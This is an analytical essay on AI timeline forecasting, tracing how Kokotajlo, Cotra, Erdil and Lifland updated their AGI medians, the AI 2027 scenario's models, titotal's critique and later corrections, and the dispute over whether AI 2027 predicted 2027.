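The participants also noticed at the time that the stages were ambiguous. Someone asked Erdil why he would be at 95% by stage 5 when his timeline was several decades long. He said he had read "basically doing all the work by itself" as covering everything involved in running an AI company, and a system that could do all that would almost certainly be AGI. If the AI was only doing the research, he would be far below 95% and might not move at all between stages 4 and 5. His stage 5 estimate could therefore change by up to 65 percentage points depending on how he read one phrase in a hastily written paragraph.

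Kokotajlo looked forward to comparing the scenario with events over the next three years. Erdil warned that its stages were so vague that it would be hard to tell whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought the comparison was still worth making.

### First reckoning, early 2025

LessWrong's annual review of its best posts brought people back to the debate around the start of 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the debate held up well. He judged Kokotajlo's scenario somewhat too aggressive about 2024, though not by a huge amount, and couldn't tell whether Kokotajlo had meant it as his main prediction or as an optimistic case.

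Kokotajlo answered that he had written the scenario as a thought experiment to learn how people would update, and that it was not his median forecast. He said his median for AGI had been 2027 and apologized for not making this clearer. Critics complain about this kind of reply after a partial miss, but what he wrote at the time supports it. He had introduced the idea as a scenario in which AGI arrives by "some very soon date", and his credence at stage 0 was 50% for AGI by 2027, about a year after the scenario's end. However, while still at OpenAI, he had also told a commenter that he predicted basically the same scenario, though it would probably take slightly longer. The scenario was therefore close to his real forecast, and his defense accounts for a delay of about a year.

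His median was still 2027. In 2024, models had done better than he expected on tests of long tasks, but big new models had come out more slowly than he expected, and GPT-5 had not yet been released. Leaving the median unchanged was defensible, because a missed stage 2 called for a drop of perhaps 6 to 15 points and he cited the long-task results as evidence in the other direction.

In her comment, Cotra handled a mixed result well. AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on programming tasks that take an expert up to a few hours, and her timelines had become substantially shorter. But she had also expected to be using an assistant that booked flights, reserved restaurant tables and did simple shopping, and she was getting almost no use out of AI. She told Kokotajlo that if such assistants had arrived in 2024, both of them would have counted it as at least some evidence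 for shorter timelines, so their absence had to be at least some evidence for longer ones. The strength of this evidence depended on whether someone had thought that superintelligence by 2027 required working assistants in 2024. She thought many people strongly believed this, Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and she was in between. She said her timelines would have matched his if she had seen both the assistants and the fast progress on benchmarks.

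Kokotajlo called this reasonable, but pointed out that in his 2021 story assistants only start to work properly in 2026. That is true of the story, but it leaves out his later expectation that the USB stick purchase would work by 2024. It also leaves out stage 2 of the 2023 scenario, which had a hugely popular general assistant in the third quarter of that year. His own credences went from 50% to 65% at that stage. He could fairly say the effect was small, but Cotra was right about its direction.

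Some progress came earlier than Erdil had expected. In the debate he had sketched a median world in which AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years and a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year in ten. Greenblatt expected the gold medal in 2025 and, based on the revenue trend, the $30 billion in 2026, which would be two to three times as fast as Erdil had thought. (Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did reach the gold-medal standard in July 2025.) Erdil replied in *All of Ege Erdil's Comments + Replies*, shortening his forecast for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He said he wasn't shortening it by a factor of two or three, because progress on coherence over long tasks and on acting independently was still roughly on trend.

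If he had divided by two or three, his median would have been 13 to 20 years away. He moved in the right direction and explained why he stopped where he did. His explanation fits what he said in 2023, when he expected AI to be valuable in ten years but still have bizarre weaknesses. But he had never said how much a gold medal or a revenue figure should change his forecast, so nobody can tell whether ten years was the right amount.

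### Second reckoning, 2026

Sometime in the first nine months of 2026, Kokotajlo returned to the thread and wrote that several stages had happened a few months late. He put the world at roughly stage 4. The main exception was that models did not yet truly learn continually, although companies were updating them about once a month with further training.

Another commenter noted that the scenario puts stage 4 in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves about two and a half years for "AGI by 2027". The commenter argued that if the world had reached what people had imagined as stage 4, Kokotajlo should now give AGI within roughly two and a half years a probability of about 90%, Cotra 75% and Erdil 30%. The commenter believed that all three gave lower probabilities than their own update rules implied, but allowed that other news might have offset part of the update.

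Erdil replied that he couldn't remember how he had understood stage 4. He did not think there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI over the next few years, so he thought he must have pictured something more impressive in 2023. He also claimed that his warning about vagueness had come true, unlike many of his predictions about the speed of AI progress, which had been consistently too pessimistic.

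This reasoning defeats the purpose of writing down 30%, which was to test whether his beliefs would follow his rule. He used the fact that they hadn't as evidence about what the rule meant, and anyone could claim to have kept any rule by reasoning that way. "Superintelligent AGI" is also a stronger condition than the one in the original question, which was only about AGI.

His second argument is better. He said that events had moved at about the 75th to 80th percentile of the speed he expected in late 2023, and that only the 90th or higher would have justified going from 6% to 30%. The arithmetic roughly supports him. If he thought in 2023 that things had a 25% chance of moving at least this fast, learning that they had could raise his 6% credence to at most 6/25, or 24%. If he put that chance at 20%, the maximum is exactly 30%, but he would reach it only if he had thought AGI by 2027 impossible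 in every slower world and if events might still turn out to be among the very fastest. So the right update may well have been smaller than a move to 30%. However, the percentile is a rough impression formed afterwards, and he gave no new figure for AGI.

Kokotajlo then said it wasn't clear that stage 4 had arrived. He said stage 3 was arguably a better description, but he thought the world was closer to stage 4 and suggested interpolating between the two. The midpoint gives credences of 80% for Kokotajlo, 62.5% for Cotra and 22.5% for Erdil.

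Interpolation doesn't remove the gap in his own case. He had said that even at stage 3 he would put the chance at 70%, with a little under three years to go. His January 2026 median of December 2030 means he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving in the next three years. That forecast is even slightly less bullish than his starting forecast of a 50% chance in about four years. The newer median may refer to a more demanding kind of AGI, but in 2023 he expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, so by his own estimate the difference in definition should account for about a year at most.

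Lateness doesn't explain it either. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives one year after stage 4. If everything takes 1.7 times as long, it arrives about 20 months after stage 4, still well within the commenter's window.

### Stretching the scenario

Erdil proposed multiplying the time between the debate and each predicted event by 1.7, which means AI had advanced at about 59% of the scenario's speed. He thought stage 2 had arguably arrived in the second quarter of 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model made agents a big deal for the first time he could remember. He put stage 3 in the fourth quarter of that year, when he became comfortable letting AI write code without reviewing all of it.

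The debate took place on 10 November 2023, according to Erdil's list of posts. Stage 4 was due 644 days later, in the middle of the third quarter of 2025. Multiplying that wait by 1.7 gives 1,095 days, which moves stage 4 to November 2026. Stage 6 was due 1,009 days after the debate, and the same multiplication gives 1,715 days, which moves it to July 2028.

| Stage | In the scenario | Erdil's estimate of when it happened | Scenario stretched by 1.7 | Scenario plus nine months |
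|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 2024 | Not given | Q2 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| 2 | Q3 2024 | Q2 2025 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 |
| 3 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2025 |
| 4 | Q3 2025 | Not given | Q4 2026 | Q2 2026 |
| 5 | Q1 2026 | Not given | Q3 2027 | Q4 2026 |
| 6 | Q3 2026 | Not given | Q3 2028 | Q2 2027 |

The last column is not Erdil's, but it fits his two estimates better than his own factor does. By his dating, both stages came three quarters late, as they would if the delay were a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the length of the forecast. The same question arose in the earlier argument about Hofstadter's law, where Kokotajlo wanted to add a delay and the others wanted to multiply by a factor. His 2026 remark that the stages were "a few months" late also treats the delay as an addition. Choosing between adding and multiplying changes the date of superintelligence by more than a year.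 Two loosely dated stages can't settle which is right, especially since moving either by one quarter would change the answer.

The scenario as written has clearly failed, because superintelligence did not arrive by the scenario's last date, the third quarter of 2026.

Kokotajlo accepted the stretch, but repeated that the scenario had not been his prediction. He quoted his 2023 statement that he expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year after that, and concluded that his real forecast was the scenario stretched by another one to two years. Adding one year to the wait for stage 6 multiplies it by 1.36, and adding two multiplies it by 1.72, so Erdil's 1.7 is at the slow end of the range Kokotajlo now gives. Two years is a large addition to a scenario that lasts less than three. Kokotajlo had described the difference as "slightly longer" in 2023 and "just one year" in early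 2025. His 2023 statement does support a date in late 2027 or 2028 for superintelligence, so he didn't invent the range afterwards, but the gap he describes between the scenario and his forecast has grown a little each time.

### How much the vagueness excuses

There is a good case that the stages were too vague for anyone to have broken a promise. Stage 4 alone contains at least five claims. AI was writing a great deal of code by 2026, as the scenario predicted. Many programmers were treating it as a coworker, but one reader doubted that other people did, and still used AI mostly as a chatbot. The same thread contains doubts that training on customers' tasks was an important source of new abilities. In the scenario, researchers at the leading companies were also about twice as productive, while the AI Futures Project's figure for AI progress overall was 1.2x. The two measures differ, since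 researchers can work faster but still have to wait for the same computers, but the gap is large.

The missing pieces may have mattered most. A model that keeps learning new skills on the job without levelling off is a much stronger sign of imminent AGI than a model that many programmers like. If continual learning was what took Kokotajlo from 70% to 90%, he was right not to go to 90% without it. Erdil warned about the vagueness in 2023, before anybody could know whom it would help.

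The case against them is that, if the commenter was right, all three ended up below the credences they had written down, and nobody resolved a doubtful point in favor of a larger update. Erdil could say that he had pictured something else, but Kokotajlo had written the stages himself and had just called the description of stage 4 basically right. He could still honestly be below 70% if he had overestimated how much he would learn from seeing a stage 3 or stage 4 system, perhaps because coding agents sped up research less than he expected. That would be a real change of mind, and useful for other forecasters to know about. In the thread, though, he questioned which stage the world had reached and left the credences as they were.

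Kokotajlo's rule required him to become much more confident that AGI was close, and he didn't. This is not the failure critics usually have in mind. Someone who wanted to sustain the hype would have announced that stage 4 had arrived and quoted the 90%.

The exercise would have been better if the three had also split each stage into separate claims, chosen a judge, and said in advance what a miss or a late arrival would mean. Kokotajlo sketched an improved version under the debate, and he and others have since run several. He reported that participants got more from having to write out their own median scenario than from the discussion.

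### Two conditions that are still open

In the comments under the debate, a commenter argued that language models lacked long-term memory and the ability to work by exploring and revising, so they would not be able to do a week-long software project any time soon. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI needed progress on both. He expected significant progress within one to three years, and said that if four years passed without it he would admit he had been totally wrong about something. By late 2025 Erdil was willing to let AI write code without checking everything, which suggests that models have become much better at exploring and revising. The evidence of progress on memory is weaker, since Kokotajlo said in 2026 that true continual learning was still missing.

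The other commitment came out of a dinner with Erdil. Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments but would need engineers to code them. He reported that the two had found a way to test their disagreement, by seeing when AI assistants could replace those engineers, writing and debugging the code while he designed most of the experiments and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15. If it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position; otherwise, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

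This is a much better signpost than any stage of the scenario because it concerns a single ability, has a date, and commits both men to an update whichever way it turns out. However, they did not agree on how large the update should be, and the person best placed to say whether the AI can do the job is Kokotajlo, who has a stake in the answer. The terms also come from Kokotajlo's own summary of the conversation, which he ended by asking Erdil whether it was accurate.

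Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil has recorded a verdict in the thread. The four years run until at least November 2027, so Kokotajlo can't have lost yet. Given the progress in coding that Erdil described, Kokotajlo will probably win, if he hasn't already, and then it will be Erdil's turn to revise his forecast.

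## How the AI 2027 authors' medians moved later in 2025

In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027, as it had been since the end of 2022. A year later it had moved to December 2030. In between, he and his colleagues published *AI 2027* and the computer models behind its dates, outsiders found mistakes in those models, and the team built a new one. Few forecasters have documented a move to later dates so thoroughly, or given so many of their reasons at the time.

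*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onwards. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI becomes able to do all of the company's coding, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Five research supplements came with the story, including Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimates when AI will take over coding at a leading company.

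### Three milestones

The milestone in *Timelines Forecast* is the Superhuman Coder (SC). A company has an SC when 5% of its computing budget can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents have to carry out experiments but don't have to decide which ones are worth doing.

In December 2025 the team switched to a somewhat easier milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). An AC could replace a company's entire coding staff, meaning that if it were sent back to the present, the company would work as fast with the AC and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI.

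The medians below come from the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. By AGI, they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can match or beat the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The team's test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

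| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | | The "benchmarks and gaps" argument, and slower gains from pretraining |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the two models published with *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and a trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt about progress in 2025 |
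| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |

Before 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both made much larger revisions toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020, although the 2070 figure is reconstructed from the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 by mid-2024.

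### The reasons they gave

Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 two months before *AI 2027* came out. He said he had many reasons, but the main one was an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. They argued that even after AI does very well on benchmarks of research engineering, closing the remaining gaps between those tests and real work will take time. He added that he probably found this convincing because of events like the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

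The same work had the opposite effect on Lifland, moving his median earlier. Early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected, and in late 2024 those results, together with high scores on one benchmark, led him to move his median from 2035 to 2032. The finished versions led him to move it to 2031. The model thus brought the two forecasters' medians closer together, which is some evidence that neither was using it merely to justify what he already thought.

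In July Lifland gave two reasons for moving his median back to 2033. One was a set of corrections to the models. The other was "downlift", a slowdown caused by using AI. METR had run a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI. Both April models assume that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and that feedback would start later if the tools of 2025 slowed experts down. The programmers also overestimated how much AI was helping them, which casts doubt on surveys in which AI researchers report that their productivity has more than doubled. The trial didn't measure how useful later tools are. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a METR study found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland didn't say how much of his two-year move came from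 the trial.

Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August, after OpenAI released GPT-5. He recommended Greenblatt's analysis, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and said he agreed with its direction. Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress on programming tasks had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, even though companies had tried what was supposed to accelerate it. They had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had given about a 25% chance to full automation of AI research by the start of 2029. He now thought full automation within three years was roughly half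 as likely as he had before.

Of all the moves in the table, this one looks most like an ordinary response to a missed signpost.

### How the April models worked

Lifland and Jurkovic published two forecasting models. The simpler one, called time horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements. In March 2025 the best public AI model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The forecaster guesses what time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need and how quickly horizons double, and the forecasting model calculates when AI would reach that horizon.

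Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder (SC) needs a time horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks. He set this very high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Jurkovic's guess was about six weeks. Both started with the time horizon doubling every 4.5 months and considered three possibilities for later doublings. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant (exponential growth), 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and 10% that each would take 10% more.

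Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, that is 73 months. In the superexponential case, the time needed for n doublings is

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

which gives only 37 months. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtracts about a month because companies have better models than the public does, and speeds everything up as AI starts to help with research. Lifland expected an SC to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. His median from this model was August 2027.

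The second model, benchmarks and gaps, starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecaster estimates when AI will score 1.5 on it, about what the best human could score in eight hours. The best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The forecaster then adds time for each remaining gap, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for bigger codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 3.1 for handling several projects and specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for any gaps he had missed. After accounting for AI's help with research, he got a median of December 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same model and got 2032.

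Lifland's all-things-considered median for an SC was 2030. He didn't simply adopt either result because he expected the factors the models left out to mostly cause delays. Jurkovic's median was 2028.

The first corrections came within weeks, through a series of changes that a reader named Peter Johnson suggested or inspired. Lifland dated them 7 May, and they moved the medians of his two models to February 2029 and March 2030. The biggest change was to account properly for diminishing returns. The original models had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely, although each further improvement tends to take more research than the last. Fixing this added 13 months to one model's forecast and 8 to the other's. Lifland put the new version on the website in June without announcing it, and later apologised for that.

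### titotal's critique

The most thorough outside review was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025). It covered the code as well as the write-up and mainly criticized the superexponential curve.

In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows, so the total time can never exceed 45 months. However many doublings an SC needs, the curve completes them all by about December 2028. Solving for the time horizon H after t months gives

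H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

which becomes infinite at 45 months. More generally, it becomes infinite after T/α months, where T is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The present time horizon and the horizon an SC needs don't appear in that expression. According to titotal, someone on Reddit had changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for an SC was still in 2026.

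Lifland gave a good answer to this objection in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He argued that the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so if today's horizon were much shorter, today's doubling time should be much longer. On that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. The first would take about 16 years, and all of them together would take about 160. The Reddit experiment shortened the horizon but didn't lengthen the doubling time to match.

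The value of α is a harder problem, because the April model fixed it at 10% with no uncertainty and little explanation. At 5% the curve becomes infinite in 2032, and at 20% in early 2027. Lifland added uncertainty about α in May, which moved his medians by only a month, but the wider range added no evidence for the 10% value. To show how little the data constrained the curve, titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

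The team defended superexponential growth on conceptual grounds. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and that AI can only reach this in a finite time if the horizon at some point grows faster than exponentially. Lifland also argued that long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project may need to learn little more to handle a two-year one. By December he thought the 45% weight on the superexponential case had been too low.

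This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends eventually, but it is weak evidence on whether the bend matters at horizons between 15 minutes and a few weeks, where AI would be in the next couple of years. Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the model, and found that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. Kokotajlo's figures also support titotal's point that the choice of curve matters a lot. With Kokotajlo's settings for the new model, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034, which is as large as any revision the team made in 2025.

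Another of the critique's tests was to run the model back to 2022. The result implied that AI was multiplying the speed of research by about 0.6. This makes no sense if 1 means research without AI, and it contradicted Jurkovic's estimate that AI had helped slightly. The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow at a steady percentage rate, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. As a result, the model had AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 3.06x halfway to an SC, instead of the intended 1.87x. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later.

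The second model also had a problem. *Timelines Forecast* shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. The forecasters instead entered their own dates for reaching the top score, which were quite different from the curve's. The team replied, correctly, that it had listed those dates and that adjusting a fitted curve by judgment is legitimate. It agreed that the write-up had been unclear and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

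### A curve from outside the model

*AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons rising steeply to the superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. After publication, Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo added new AI models' results to versions of the graph and said the results seemed to support the prediction, though Kokotajlo cautioned that it was far too early to call. But the curve hadn't come from either timelines model. It was a simplified sketch that Lifland had meant to replace with real model output, but he ran out of time. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the models used 10%, and the team later found that a bug had stopped the curve from following even the 15% rule.

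The team apologised, but argued that the mistake had made its case look weaker than it was. During 2025 the sketch was higher than a typical model run that reached an SC in March 2027, so a result that matched the sketch was well ahead of the model. The team was right about the direction of the error, but its argument doesn't help readers who took the close fit as a sign that the model worked, because the curve they saw wasn't the model's. But by December, Lifland was attributing part of his revision to 80% time horizons having grown more slowly than he had predicted.

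Together, the corrections that Johnson and titotal prompted moved the time horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder (SC) from August 2027 to November 2029. The model's probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and called such corrections normal for a young field. That may be so, but these nearly doubled the expected wait, from 28 months to 55, and close to a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks of publication.

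The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised how both sides handled the exchange. He also credited Kokotajlo with moving from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, but Kokotajlo had made that move in February, before publication. Lifland at first underestimated how much the errors mattered, replying within five hours of the critique that it wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median. He later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would, and by July his own median for AGI had moved later by two years.

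### The December model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both April models at the end of the year. It has three stages. In the first, a company's computing power and staff produce better algorithms, with diminishing returns. Computing power and algorithms together make up "effective compute", and the model extrapolates METR's time horizons as effective compute grows. An automated coder (AC) arrives when the time horizon reaches a level the forecaster chooses. AI also contributes to the research before then, but it has to share a limited supply of computers for experiments.

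The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher and can take over AI research completely. In the third stage, AI improves itself, and the model estimates how long AI will take to reach TED-AI and then superintelligence.

Lifland compared the old and new models by running each once with his median inputs. The old time horizon model, before any corrections, gave a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 with superexponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three years later than the second. He broke down the five-year difference as follows.

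| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | About 1 year |
| New estimates for various inputs, mainly about time horizons | About 1 year |

The first row combines diminishing returns, the bug that titotal's test exposed, and a less optimistic assumption about how useful AI is along the way. The team was still correcting the comparison in January. An earlier wording of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), put the difference at about three years.

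Progress after coding is automated is also slower in the new model. In April, Lifland had estimated his AGI date by adding a year to his SC date. His new medians were mid-2032 for an AC and the start of 2035 for TED-AI, a gap of two and a half years. His AGI median was now three and a half years later than in April. Roughly two of those years came from the later coding date and the rest from the longer gap. An AC is easier to achieve than an SC, so the two years attributed to coding are, if anything, an underestimate.

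METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) checked how much the result depended on the details by using a stripped-down model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032, so forecasting dates in the early 2030s doesn't require the full model's complexity. But the simpler model takes its basic approach from the full one, so it would share some of its mistakes.

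### Was the move the right size?

The passing of time without AGI explains very little of this shift. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about 29 months. Suppose he had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in those nine months, which is surely generous, and a 10% chance in each year around 2028. By the survival formula, his new median should have been the 52.5th percentile of his old forecast, three months later than his old median. Lifland's forecast was more spread out, so the same 5% might justify a shift of six months, but his median moved by 42 months. It went from about six years away in April to about nine years away in January.

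The forecasters decided that they had been wrong in April, and weren't just pushing the date back one year for every year that passed. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the modeling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Evidence accounts for at most about a third of the model's five-year shift. In his breakdown, Lifland attributed only 0.6 years directly to slower growth in time horizons. The share reaches a third only if the whole row for computing power and staff also counts as evidence, since it reflects a new view of how fast companies will grow.

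It fits Kokotajlo's own forecasts less well. By August, four months before the new model came out, he had already moved his forecast from 2028 to the end of 2029, citing a discussion of how AI had progressed that year. In November he said events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. When the new model came out, he moved his forecast later again, by less than a year. He wrote in December that he had lengthened his timelines because he was mostly going with the model over his intuition, which was still that an AC was no more than five years away. He may have seen early results from the model before the autumn, but the dated statements suggest that he responded mainly to events, while Lifland responded mainly to corrections.

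In April, Lifland had put his SC median at 2030, later than either model's, because he expected the models to contain mistakes that made their forecasts too early. Once corrected, they gave November 2029 and March 2030, almost the same as his own median. If he had allowed for the mistakes correctly, finding them should hardly have changed his forecast. He could reasonably answer that the size of the errors made him suspect there were more, and that METR's trial was separate evidence, but he hasn't said how much weight each had.

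Over a longer period his median looks steadier, because his move to a later date in 2025 mostly reversed an earlier shift that he should not have made. His median was 2035 in mid-2024, moved to 2031 largely because of the models, and was back at 2035 by November 2025, after he found out how many errors the models contained.

Most of the errors also made the forecasts too early. The May update lists seven changes and their effect on each of the two models. Of those fourteen effects, nine move the date later by up to 13 months, three move it earlier by at most three months, and two are zero. All four rows of the December comparison are delays. Honest mistakes should make a forecast too early about as often as too late, so this imbalance is some sign that the team looked harder for problems when a result seemed too late than when it seemed about right. Lifland has said that he tried not to tune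 the inputs to fit what he already believed, but probably did so to some extent. Part of the imbalance has an innocent explanation, because the people who searched the code most carefully were sceptics, who would be more likely to notice errors that made AI come too soon.

The team published the new model's date for SC as well as AC, so readers can see the full five-year delay. The AC date alone could have hidden the delay, because AC is an easier milestone and arrives sooner.

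### What they had committed to beforehand

In its history of these forecasts, the AI Futures Project gives a reason for nearly every change, but doesn't cite an earlier commitment to move a date by a set amount if a particular event happened. The April model comes closest to such a commitment, since anyone could put a new value into the published code and see how far the date shifted.

One input, the doubling time, can be checked this way. By early December the team's estimate of it had risen from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. With Lifland's ten-year requirement and the middle of that range, the superexponential path to an SC takes 47 months instead of 37. AI's help with research would shrink that ten-month difference, so Lifland's figure of 0.6 years, or about seven months, is roughly what his April model implied. The team had offered money to anyone who found a bug, but no rule could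 have set the size of those revisions in advance, because nobody can say how far they will move on finding a mistake they don't know about.

In the December post, Kokotajlo listed what would change his mind over the next year. If benchmark trends continued at their current pace or accelerated, his timelines would get shorter. AI revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of 2x or less would be evidence for longer ones. He also wanted better measurements of coding uplift. He didn't say how much his timelines would change, but he published the directions before the results were in.

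He was less careful about some private information, which he wrote had pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. He said he would look again in one to three months, when he knew more, and that he expected this update to make his timelines shorter. Under conservation of expected evidence, he should generally have already made any change he expected to make. He could still have been consistent if he saw a small chance of a large move towards longer timelines, but he didn't say so, and he left his median where it was.

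## The dispute over whether AI 2027 had predicted 2027

Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had been moving his median later since February 2025, but the change only became a public quarrel that November. He wrote on X that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario, which readers had been arguing about for seven months. He added that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer still. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon answered "bro what", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025).

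Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had dismissed the scenario as fiction when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that the United States had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around a myth. Marcus noted that Vice President JD Vance had mentioned the scenario by name. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry because he felt misled. By December, Krishnan was writing that "timelines keep expanding".

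The critics conflated two accusations. The first was that the authors had invented the later dates once 2027 began to look wrong. The second was that they had let people think 2027 was their prediction and were now citing inconspicuous caveats to avoid blame.

### What the authors disclosed

AI 2027 itself included the later dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" on the website, but wrote in a footnote to those words that they disagreed somewhat about timelines, that their median date for AGI was somewhat later than the story's, and that the story showed something like their mode. The timelines supplement gave Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (SC) as 2030, three years after the story's date.

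Scott Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post for AI 2027 "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing, and the other authors' medians were later. They had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast.

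*Comments on AI 2027*, an early critique on LessWrong, called the title "very odd" because the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. If those medians were right, the critic wrote, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Lifland replied that each author considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for a superhuman coder and gave at least about a 20% chance of having one by then. Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%, with a median of early 2028. Lifland sympathised with the worry about lost credibility and said that perhaps they should have set the story over a longer period. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the same month, Max Harms wrote that nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to go as fast as depicted, except perhaps Nikola Jurkovic. A commenter replied that they didn't expect it either.

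Kokotajlo repeated this publicly on 22 August. In a post that FutureSearch later quoted, he wrote that his median had been 2028 at publication and had since moved to 2029. He said almost exactly the same thing in November. His odds were public before the dispute, which the "off on timing" defense requires.

### What most people heard

The best evidence for the critics is Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column about the launch, which also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Kokotajlo told Roose that the team predicted autonomous agents that would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Roose also wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in two to three years, which leaves room for 2028, and Kokotajlo later said he had mentioned his longer timelines in the interview. But anyone who knew the forecast only from this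 column had good reason to think he was predicting 2027.

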